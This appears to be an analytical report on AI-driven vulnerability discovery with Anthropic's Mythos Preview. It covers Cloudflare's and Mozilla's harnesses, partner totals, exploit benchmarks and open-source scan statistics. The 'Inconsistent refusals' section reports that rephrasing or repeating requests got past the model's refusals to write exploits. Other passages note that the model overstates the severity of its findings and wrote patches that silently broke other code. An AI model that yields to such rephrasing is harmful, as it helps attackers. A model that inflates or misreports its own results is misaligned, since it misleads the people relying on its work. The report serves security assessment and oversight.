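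The agent's findings were also hard to use, because a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare found that reports hedged with words like "possibly" and "could in theory" vastly outnumbered the solid ones. False positives were more common in projects written in C and C++, which allow memory errors that Rust largely prevents.

A coding agent still worked well for a researcher who already had a lead to investigate. Cloudflare built a harness around Mythos Preview to search whole repositories, and used the model to help improve the harness.

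### Cloudflare's harness, stage by stage

The harness has eight stages. As an illustration, suppose that several Cloudflare services read the headers of incoming web requests with a library that mishandles very long headers.

Cloudflare calls the first stage recon. An agent reads the repository from the top down, gives each subsystem to a helper agent, and writes a document that describes how to build the code, where outside data enters, and where data passes from less trusted parts to more trusted ones. The agent also writes the first list of tasks. In the example, the document would record that the library handles data from strangers.

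Agents then search the code for vulnerabilities. Each task combines one kind of attack with one part of the code, such as memory errors in the function that copies the header. About fifty agents usually work at the same time, each with a few helpers, and they can compile and run small test programs. One agent gives the function an overlong header, and the function crashes.

A separate agent then tries to disprove the finding. It has a different prompt and can't report findings of its own, so its only task is to look for mistakes in the first agent's work. Cloudflare found that having a second agent challenge the first removed far more noise than telling one agent to be careful.

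In the fourth stage, gapfill, the hunters flag code that they looked at but did not search thoroughly, and the harness puts it back in the queue. Without this step, the model tends to drift towards the kinds of attack that have already worked. The harness then merges duplicates. If three hunters reached the faulty copying function by three different routes, their findings become one record.

Cloudflare considers the next stage, tracing, the most important. By this point the harness has found a flaw in the library but has not established that an outsider can reach it. For each service that uses the library, another agent checks whether attacker-controlled data can reach the faulty function from outside the system. If one service rejects long headers on arrival and another passes them to the library, only the second exposes the flaw to attackers.

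In the feedback stage, the harness creates new hunting tasks for the second service, because it has found that attackers can reach the flaw there. Finally, an agent writes a report in a fixed format, corrects any formatting errors and submits it to a database.

Mozilla had less need for a separate tracing stage because its test cases ran in the browser itself, so a page that crashed Firefox had already reached the flaw. A crash in a shared library doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the flaw, and Cloudflare found that models did better when it asked "Is this code buggy?" and "Can an attacker reach it?" separately.

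Cloudflare tuned the harness to over-report so that it would miss fewer bugs. It said findings from Mythos Preview had clearer steps for reproducing the problem and needed less work to accept or reject, but it didn't publish a false-positive rate or say how many findings each stage removed. Its post didn't give a total number of bugs either, but four days later Anthropic put the total at 2,000.

Cloudflare also let the model write some patches. A few fixed the original bug but silently broke something else the code depended on, which Cloudflare cited as one reason not to rely on faster patching alone. Ben Asher and colleagues had recommended in March that anyone using a model to write patches should automatically test that the bug is gone and that the program still works. The second test is harder because a test suite covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

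### How much came from the model

Cloudflare also tried other leading models in its harness. They found many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, and some reasoned about them better than Cloudflare had expected. But they did worse than Mythos Preview at combining several bugs into an attack. They would identify an interesting bug, explain why it mattered and then stop without establishing whether anyone could exploit it.

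Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs, which would normally sit in a backlog, into a single, more serious exploit. If a model can do this reliably, rating each flaw separately will underestimate the danger of some combinations. But Cloudflare gave no figures for any of this, and thought a clean comparison with earlier models would be difficult.

Mozilla's figures do not come from a controlled comparison. The Next Web pointed out that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities, more than twelve times the 22 found by Opus 4.6, but the 22 came from a two-week scan by Anthropic and the 271 from a harness that Mozilla's engineers had spent weeks refining. The April figures look like a fairer test, with about 308 fixes from Mythos Preview and about 37 from other models in the same harness. But Mozilla did not report how long each model ran or how much code it searched, and Opus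 4.6 had already found some of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in earlier months.

Davi Ottenheimer, president of the consultancy flyingpenguin, criticised Mozilla for not publishing a transparent comparison. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), he ran two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, in his own harness. They found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents, and two matched bugs Mythos Preview had found. He concluded that the talk of danger was "all marketing and no real results".

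The complaint about the missing comparison is fair, and the test supports Cloudflare's observation that other models can find some of the same bugs. But two matching bugs can't show that cheap models would have found most of the 271, and Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month are real results regardless of which model was used.

The best-controlled evidence comes from Anthropic's own test, in which both models tried to write exploits for the same Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. Anthropic reported that in 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, but did not complete the exploit. Like Cloudflare's comparison, this suggests that the new model's advantage was larger in writing exploits than in finding bugs.

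That skill probably raised Mozilla's count as well, because Mozilla's harness made the findings trustworthy by counting only bugs that the model could demonstrate. If two models flagged the same hundred possible flaws, but one could write a working test case for eighty of them and the other for ten, the harness would count eight times as many bugs for the first model.

### Inconsistent refusals

The version of Mythos Preview that Cloudflare used lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put on their generally available models. The model still refused some legitimate requests, but inconsistently. It declined to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory errors, then refused to write a demonstration exploit. Cloudflare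 got a different answer when it rephrased the request, and even an identical request could succeed in one run and fail in the next.

Cloudflare concluded that these refusals could not serve as a complete safety barrier, and that any similarly capable model would need additional safeguards before general release. An attacker could rephrase or repeat a request. The refusals also make a defender's results harder to interpret, because a harness that sends out thousands of tasks may treat unsearched code as clean unless it records which tasks the model declined.

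### Could defenders find every flaw?

In Mozilla's announcement, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded from the 271 fixes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. An attacker can spend months of expert work looking for a flaw that automated tools miss. If a model can cheaply find whatever an expert can, developers can find the flaw first and the attacker's work yields nothing.

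Two observations supported the argument. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans could find and the model couldn't. It also hadn't seen the model find any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley considered the second observation encouraging because, if the model had found flaws beyond human understanding, each more powerful model might have revealed another layer of them. He didn't expect that, because people design software like Firefox in modules so that others can reason about it.

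The argument has a gap, though, because finding examples of every known kind of flaw doesn't mean finding every flaw of each kind. Elite researchers could in principle have found the 20-year-old bug, but none reported it in 20 years. Mythos Preview makes searching much easier, but Mozilla had no way to count the flaws that both the model and the experts had missed. It is also easier to judge whether an expert could have found a bug once somebody has pointed it out.

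Developers change Firefox constantly, and new code brings new bugs, so Mozilla planned to have the model examine each change as it enters the code. Holley acknowledged in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, software could become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding its bugs could grow as fast as the models improve.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla is well placed to do both because it employs a security team and sends Firefox updates directly to users.

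By 7 May Mozilla was more cautious, writing that it hadn't "bottomed" on the browser's hidden bugs. Outsiders kept finding serious ones through the summer. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 153, dated 21 July, credited an outside researcher with a high-severity sandbox escape. Its advisory for Firefox 154, dated 18 August (Mozilla, 2026), listed another, along with two high-severity use-after-free errors that Amy Burnett of OpenAI had reported in the browser's handling of JavaScript and WebAssembly, the area where Anthropic had begun its search. Some of these flaws may have been in code written after April, but unless all of them were, four months of scanning with Mythos Preview had left serious flaws for others to find.

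## 22 May 2026: the partners' 10,000 serious vulnerabilities

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that after one month most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Several partners had told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla and Cloudflare explained how they had searched their own code, but for most other organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the public account of the first weeks is a few sentences in Anthropic's report.

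The opening of Anthropic's report credited the 10,000 serious vulnerabilities to "we and our approximately 50 partners", but a later passage credited them to the partners alone. News coverage differed in the same way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* attributed the total to Anthropic and its partners, while TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* attributed it to the invited companies.

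Both versions can be true, because if the partners alone found more than 10,000, so did the partners and Anthropic together. The total almost certainly excludes Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, although someone who read only the opening might think it was included. Anthropic reported that scan separately, with 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical, and described the open-source flaws as additional to the partners'. If a total of about 10,000 included those 6,202, the partners would have found only about 3,800. Yet 26 partners with 200 findings each, roughly the least that "most" and "hundreds" can mean, would already have found 5,200.

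### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not say who rated the partners' findings as high or critical. The model, the partners' security teams, or both may have done it.

Anthropic also did not say how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities an engineer had confirmed. For the open-source scan, it published separate counts of the flaws the model had suggested, reviewers had confirmed and maintainers had fixed. For the partners, it published only the number they had "found", which could mean candidates or confirmed flaws. It did not say how many had been fixed, so the total doesn't show how much safer the partners' software had become.

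Anthropic may have counted some flaws more than once in the total. Large technology companies build on much of the same open-source code, which partners could also scan, so two partners may have found the same flaw in a shared library.

The partners averaged about 200 each, but Anthropic did not say how the findings were distributed among them, so a few very large companies could account for much of the total.

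The tenfold increase is even harder to interpret, because Anthropic didn't name the partners that reported it or say what they had compared. A company that had spent little on looking for flaws could find ten times as many just by starting to look seriously.

### What the companies reported themselves

Cloudflare is the only partner for which the report gives a separate count. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own post gave none of these figures, but said the company had triaged and validated every vulnerability from the work and fixed those that needed action. If Anthropic's 2,000 covers the same findings, that figure is better supported than the overall total.

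Anthropic said the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products, had included over five times as many patches as usual. The company's *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), dated 13 May, announced 26 CVEs covering 75 separate issues, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a typical month. These came from the company's first full scan of more than 130 products. For the first time, AI models had found most of the flaws in a monthly release.

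However, Palo Alto Networks had used several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and did not say how many of the 26 CVEs came from Mythos Preview. It noticed that different models found different flaws and recommended using more than one.

Davi Ottenheimer of flyingpenguin compared the announcement with Palo Alto Networks' list of advisories. He found 23 CVEs, three short of the announced 26, and a bulletin about Chromium browser updates. The company had rated three of these 24 entries high severity, twenty medium and one low.

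Three high-severity flaws are far fewer than the "hundreds" that most partners had supposedly found. Palo Alto Networks may be one of the exceptions. Or it may have found serious flaws but not published CVEs for them if they were in its cloud services, which it can fix without customers installing anything.

The labels are part of the explanation, because they are milder than the scores next to them. In Ottenheimer's table, 21 of the 24 entries have a CVSS score of 7.0 or more, which the NVD's bands would class as high or critical. The three that Palo Alto Networks labelled high each score 9.2, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS* (2026) warned users that those three were critical. This release therefore contains three serious flaws if counted by label, or 21 if counted by score. If some partners used their own labels and others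 used CVSS scores, Anthropic's total combines counts made by different standards.

Ottenheimer concluded more broadly that the scan had produced nothing special. He argued that commercial code scanners have found flaws of these kinds for over twenty years, and that the worst flaw in the company's products that month had nothing to do with AI. Attackers were already exploiting that flaw, a critical one in the company's firewalls, when the company disclosed it on 5 May.

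The first argument shows that the kinds of flaw were familiar, but not that older tools would have found these particular ones. The second is weaker than it looks because attackers first tried to exploit the firewall flaw on 9 April, two days after Palo Alto Networks began testing Mythos Preview, so the scan had almost no time to find it first.

Anthropic gave Microsoft as an example, quoting its statement that the number of new patches would "continue trending larger for some time". The statement comes from *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), about Microsoft's monthly security release. But Microsoft also wrote that the change was "not driven by any one model or any one change". It cited several years of growth in reports, better automation and wider use of AI, and did not mention Mythos Preview. Microsoft had also built its own scanning system, which uses several models and, according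 to Techzine, helped find 16 of the flaws fixed in May.

The May release was smaller than April's. The Record counted more than 137 fixes in May and 173 in April, while Krebs on Security (2026) put the April figure at 167 and called May a welcome respite. Microsoft said it hadn't changed its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix, so a lower threshold doesn't explain the longer-term growth. Microsoft's note supports Anthropic's point that AI is finding more flaws, but we can't tell from it how much Mythos Preview contributed.

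Anthropic presented these examples as evidence that companies were rolling out patched software more quickly. A larger release contains more fixes, but each fix may have taken as long as before. Only the Oracle example is directly about speed, since Anthropic said Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities multiple times faster than before. In April, Oracle had announced that it was using Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models, and that from May it would issue critical fixes monthly instead of quarterly to customers who run its software themselves. The new schedule could bring some fixes forward by up to two months, but Oracle gave no figure for how much faster it was finding or repairing flaws.

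The last example involves bank fraud rather than a software flaw. Anthropic said Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic, which has given the only public account of the case, did not name the bank, explain what the model had done, or say whether the bank's ordinary checks would have caught the transfer anyway.

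### A surge in public records

Public vulnerability records offer a rough check on the partners' overall results. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to rise further as more flaws entered the public record.

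Something clearly changed when the partners gained access to the model, but Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of a better model from that of more money. The partners also received up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort.

It also cited an estimate from Palo Alto Networks that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. That is roughly a seventeenfold speed-up, the closest public match for Anthropic's claim of a tenfold increase. But the estimate also covered OpenAI's models, and it compared effort rather than the number of bugs found.

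### The outside tests

Anthropic wrote that the partners' results agreed with outsiders' experience of the model. It cited Mozilla's 271 fixes, tests by two organisations, and two new academic benchmarks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model completed the first range in three of ten attempts and never completed the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version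 was the first model to complete both.

The ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

XBOW, a company whose AI agents look for flaws in live websites by attacking them, tested something closer to the partners' work. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) explains that XBOW ran versions of open-source web applications that had known flaws. The model had 80 actions, each a command or a short program, to find a flaw and demonstrate a way to exploit it. Without the source code, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and the difference grew to 55% when both models could read the code.

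Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise for the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision" for each token it produces, but did not mention the cost. XBOW expected Mythos Preview to be five times as expensive as an Opus model, and found that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often better value. Ziegler also reported that Mythos Preview tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings. If partners relied on the model's own severity ratings, this would have inflated the count of 10,000.

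The two benchmarks test whether a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit that works with V8's normal defences switched on. It earns credit for up to 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (running whatever code the attacker chooses). The grading program tests for these capabilities instead of relying on the model's claims. For example, it hides a random number in forbidden memory and checks whether the exploit returns it.

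*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the researchers gave the model an input that triggers it and two hours to build an exploit that retrieves a secret value from a protected place. Another AI model then checked whether the exploit had used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times, but 69 of those cases did not count because it had found another way in. The main results are for targets with standard defences switched off, and success rates fell substantially when the researchers switched them on.

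| Test | What counts as success | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | completing all 32 steps | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 | none |
| Cooling Tower | completing the whole attack | 3 of 10 attempts | none | none |
| ExploitBench, main version | arbitrary code execution | 18 of 41 flaws | none | none |
| ExploitGym | retrieving the secret through the intended flaw | 157 of 898 flaws | 120 | 15 |

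Mythos Preview did not lead on every measure. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, while Mythos Preview exploited 12. GPT-5.5 also achieved code execution on one ExploitBench flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's coding tool.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the ExploitBench researchers then verified the results and transcripts, according to Cheng and colleagues. ExploitGym's co-authors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its academic authors designed the benchmark and its methods.

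None of these tests examined the partners' findings. The two benchmarks supply the flaw, so they can't show how many new ones a model would find. AISI's ranges test attacks on whole networks rather than searches of source code. XBOW had the model look for flaws, but only in web applications already known to contain one. High scores make it more believable that a company with a lot of code could find hundreds of serious flaws, but they don't show how many of the partners' 10,000 are real.

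Later models have improved on some of these scores. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners as an upgrade. Anthropic described the model's results on cyber tests as only modestly above those of Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% and Mythos Preview 29.2%. The security firm FireCompass relayed Anthropic's ExploitBench scores of 78% for Mythos 5, 40% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. The next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests.

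Researchers were still using Mythos Preview as a reference point in November. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports that it scored 91.1% on 21 ExploitBench tasks, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The comparison favours Mythos Preview because the researchers chose those tasks for its earlier success in achieving code execution on them.

### Schneier's objection

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on 8 June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but wrote that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". He wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details, in effect telling the public to trust it. He also rejected the common view that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

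His point about patches can only refer to the open-source findings, since Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' vulnerabilities had been fixed. Anthropic had already explained in the May report that describing the partners' findings in full before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk. It therefore gave totals and examples, and promised much more detail once the patches were in wide use.

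That is a good reason to withhold details of how an unpatched flaw works, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out how many findings the partners had confirmed or fixed. An attacker could do very little with those numbers, and Anthropic published the equivalent ones for open-source software in the same report. The partners may not have wanted such figures published for their own products, but Anthropic didn't give that as a reason.

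One reader replied under Schneier's post that he couldn't be sure Mythos Preview wasn't better at finding flaws, because he lacked the same undisclosed data. The public evidence is mixed. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

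XBOW's results suggest that Schneier overstated his case, because Mythos Preview missed far fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 with the same number of actions. They also suggest that a company with a fixed budget might do at least as well with GPT-5.5.

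## 22 May 2026: checking the findings in open-source software

Anthropic also published figures from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it had spent a few months running with Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that together these projects underpin much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure. The figures cover the process from the model's initial report of a vulnerability to a maintainer's patch.

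### Two sets of figures

The text of Anthropic's report mostly follows the findings that the model itself rated high or critical. The table also shows who assigned the severity ratings behind each number, because the rater changes partway down.

| Serious findings, 22 May 2026 | Number | Who rated them high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 | the model |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | the model |
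| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) | the model |
| Judged real and still serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) | the model and a reviewer |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 | a maintainer or security firm, or the model if nobody had reviewed the finding |
| Patched | 75 | same as for the 530 |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 | same as for the 530 |

Anthropic's dashboard, which went online the same day, covers findings of every severity.

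| All findings, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Patched upstream | 97 |
| Advisories published | 88 |

The second set includes nearly everything in the first. For example, the 97 patched findings include the 75 serious ones, so the other 22 were of medium or low severity.

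Of the 1,900 findings that the outside firms reviewed, the model had rated about 1,750 high or critical. That leaves only about 150 reviews for the 16,817 candidates it had rated medium or low, or fewer than one in a hundred. (These numbers are approximate because the 1,752 reviewed findings rated high or critical include a few that Anthropic reviewed itself, while the 1,900 covers only the firms' reviews.) The 90.8% is therefore almost entirely a result for findings the model considered serious, and is very weak evidence about the other 16,817.

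The word "disclosed" can also mislead. Anthropic used it to mean "reported to maintainers", not "made public", as the Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith pointed out on the oss-security mailing list. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to 281 projects and had scanned 700 or more others, although Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gave 281 as the total number scanned. Anthropic might still have been reviewing findings from the other projects or waiting to report them.

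### How the two sets became mixed

Several accounts mixed figures for serious findings with figures for findings of any severity. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that 1,726 of the 6,202 serious findings had proved valid, and that 1,094 of those were high or critical. It also reported 97 patches and 88 advisories. The 1,726, 97 and 88 cover findings of any severity. The figures for serious findings are 1,587, 75 and 65, so the article overstated the number of serious flaws that maintainers had fixed by almost a third. It also described the 6,202 as part of the partners' 10,000, although Anthropic had reported them separately. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, repeated the 6,202, 1,726 and 1,094 together three days after the report.

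SecurityWeek's *Anthropic: Mythos Detected 23,000 Potential Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* started with all 23,000 candidates and ended with the 75 patches for serious flaws and the 65 advisories. It also reported that Anthropic believed the number of severe flaws might reach 6,200 as scanning continued. But 6,202 was the number of serious findings the model had already reported, before reviewers rejected or downgraded any. Anthropic expected to find more but didn't name a figure.

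Mixing the sets can make the model look worse as well as better. Shostack + Friends' *Vulnerability Finding*, a post on a security design blog, put the true-positive rate at about 17% by dividing Anthropic's estimate of 3,900 serious flaws by all 23,019 candidates. This counts every real flaw of medium or low severity as a false alarm. The post concluded that a team using the model would have to triage six findings for each one it fixed. For a team that wants only serious flaws and reads only the findings the model rates serious, the figure from Anthropic's reviews is about 1.6 (1,752 findings for 1,094 serious flaws).

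In a brief for company boards, flyingpenguin (2026) correctly noted that the 90.6% applied only to the 1,752 reviewed findings, but it also presented the results as a fall from 23,019 findings to 75 fixes. The 75 fixes were only for serious flaws, and maintainers could not have fixed the thousands of findings that Anthropic had not yet sent them. They had patched 14% of the 530 serious findings they had received. Anthropic said this number was low partly because the reports were recent and partly because maintainers already had too much to do.

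### What the outside firms did

The six outside firms triaged most of the candidates that Anthropic wanted checked, and triage was supposed to include reproducing each problem. If a finding was real, someone checked whether the project had already fixed it and then wrote a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic's disclosure policy also calls for a suggested patch, if the company has one, and a label on any report that originated with AI. Anthropic said the human review was the step that limited how fast it could disclose findings.

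An outside firm could also do the reporting, as the security firm Calif did for a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the library reused nonces, numbers that should never repeat, when it encrypted data with one method. Claude and the outside firm rated the flaw's severity high, but wolfSSL's maintainers rated it medium.

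On the same page, Anthropic noted that the finding came from reading the code and that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program, so "reproduced" could overstate how a finding had been checked. An expert can often confirm a repeated nonce by reading the code, and wolfSSL evidently accepted this finding. But Mozilla's test counted a finding only if the program failed, and the review did not always require that.

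The 1,129 direct reports had not gone through this process, and Anthropic warned on the dashboard that they might include false positives. The model had rated only 175 of them high or critical. Maintainers had responded to 1,451 of the 1,596 total reports, so they had responded to at least 984 of the direct ones, but even a confirmation that the report had arrived counted as a response.

### What a "true positive" includes

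Anthropic's count of true positives included duplicates and flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. This was because the firms told Anthropic how many bugs they had confirmed, but it could learn what the maintainers thought only after the maintainers had read the reports.

A firm might confirm that a malformed settings file can crash a program, and the maintainers might reply that anyone able to change that file already controls the computer, so the crash gives an attacker no new power. Anthropic would still count the finding as a true positive. VulnCheck later listed several questions that maintainers can answer, including whether an attacker can reach the faulty component and whether the flaw lies outside the project's security boundary.

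Duplicates were also a problem. Garrity found several cases where a patch appeared to predate Anthropic's report. In a similar example Garrity gave, the security company AISLE had discovered an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many of its reports duplicated other findings of its own.

The 90.6% therefore measures only how often a reviewer agreed that the model had found a real bug. Anthropic acknowledged that reviewers could wrongly confirm or reject a bug, and called the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact". It considered patches a more reliable measure, but a slow one.

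The 62.4% figure is more useful for deciding how much to trust the model's warnings. Reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 serious findings as not real. They judged another 493 real but did not confirm the high or critical rating, which left 1,094. The model's findings were usually real flaws, but its severity ratings were much less reliable.

This was worse than in April, when Carlini and colleagues reported exact agreement on severity in 89% of 198 reviews. In May, reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 69% of the findings they judged real (1,094 of 1,587). Exact agreement must have been even lower, because a finding downgraded from critical to high still counted among the 1,094.

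The choice of findings may explain the difference. A table on Anthropic's November dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and exact agreement is back at 88%. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% at one of those two levels. But the table covers only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings, so one that a firm has downgraded is less likely to appear. If the 198 reports in April were selected in a similar way, they would have made the model's ratings look more accurate than they were.

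### The estimate of 3,900 serious flaws

Anthropic estimated that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software even if the model found nothing more. It applied the 62.4% to all the findings that the model had rated serious:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of these. The other 2,780 or so, more than two thirds of the estimate, are a prediction of how many of the 4,450 findings still awaiting review will be confirmed.

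If the 1,752 reviewed findings were a random sample, the prediction would be quite precise. The standard error of the 62.4% would be √(0.624 × 0.376 ÷ 1,752), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be 60.2% to 64.7%, which gives between 3,730 and 4,010 serious flaws. Treating the reviewed findings as settled and applying the uncertainty only to the rest would narrow the range slightly, to between 3,750 and 3,990.

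The sample probably wasn't random, though, since Anthropic had been sending its most severe findings to reviewers first. Echo, a software supply chain company whose analysis Help Net Security reported in September, also doubted that the sample was random and thought the high true-positive rate might apply only to the best candidates.

This could inflate the estimate, because a finding that the model rates critical can drop one level and still be high, while one that starts at high drops out of the count. If the firms began with the critical findings, a larger share of the later ones would drop out. The estimate could also be too low if the model's most alarming reports were also its most exaggerated. Anthropic didn't publish separate results for critical and high findings in May, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

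If the 4,450 remaining findings held up at half the rate of the reviewed ones, about 1,390 of them would be serious. The estimated total would fall to about 2,480, far below the bottom of the confidence interval.

The interval also assumes that findings are independent, but many come from the same projects. If the maintainers of a large project decide that a whole class of input is outside their threat model, dozens of findings can lose their importance at once. Because the 1,094 includes duplicates, the 3,900 does too, so the number of distinct new flaws would be lower.

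Even so, Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was better supported in May than at the launch, because reviewers had by then confirmed 1,094. For open-source software, the claim of "thousands" still depended on the projection.

### Why 530 and 827 do not add up to 1,094

Anthropic wrote that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and that another 827 confirmed ones were waiting to be disclosed. Together these come to 1,357, more than the 1,094 serious flaws that reviewers had confirmed.

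Part of the difference comes from the direct reports, the 175 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without review. The 530 includes those that Claude itself rated as serious, so up to a third of the "disclosed" serious flaws may have had no independent check before maintainers received them. None of the 175 should be in the 1,094, which counts only reviewed findings.

Subtracting them leaves 1,182, which is still too many. Differences in severity ratings probably account for the rest. The 1,094 includes only findings that the model, and then a reviewer, rated high or critical. For the 530 and the 827, Anthropic used the maintainers' or the security firm's rating where it had one. If the model rated a flaw medium and the firm raised it to high, the flaw would be missing from the 1,094 but included in the 530 or the 827. Ratings also change in the other direction, since a maintainer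 may lower one that a firm had confirmed. Anthropic did not publish a reconciliation, so it isn't possible to say how many findings moved each way.

The 827 figure is still important because someone had confirmed these flaws and considered them serious, but the people who could fix them did not yet know about them.

### The wolfSSL certificate flaw

Anthropic's main example from the open-source scan was another flaw in wolfSSL, a library that Anthropic said billions of devices use. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, affected how the library checks certificates.

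When a device connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a file that links the site's name to its encryption key. The certificate carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation the device already trusts. To check the signature, the device calculates a digest, a short code derived from the certificate's contents, and tests whether the signature matches it. The digest must be long enough to make forging a certificate that passes this test impractical.

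According to the public record reproduced by GCVE (2026), wolfSSL did not properly check the size of the digest or the identifiers for the signature type, so it could accept digests that were too short. The problem affected ECDSA, a common signature method, but only in copies of wolfSSL that also had another method, EdDSA or ML-DSA, switched on. The attacker needed to know the certificate authority's public key, which is a small obstacle because authorities publish those keys.

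The record describes the result as "reduced security" of certificate checks. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. The two descriptions are compatible, since Anthropic described what an attacker could do without the check that the record describes as missing.

Outside assessments support the critical rating. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194*, the official record, gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with finding it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.3 under version 4.0 of CVSS and 9.1 under an older version. The Hacker News quoted the 9.1. BeyondMachines reported that the software company Red Hat had given the flaw a 10.

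Yet Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194* also says the flaw does not affect the versions of the MariaDB database that the company ships, because they use a different encryption library. A score of 10 measures how severe the flaw is where it exists, so a company still has to check whether its own products contain the faulty code. In April, CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that an attacker could not automate the attack.

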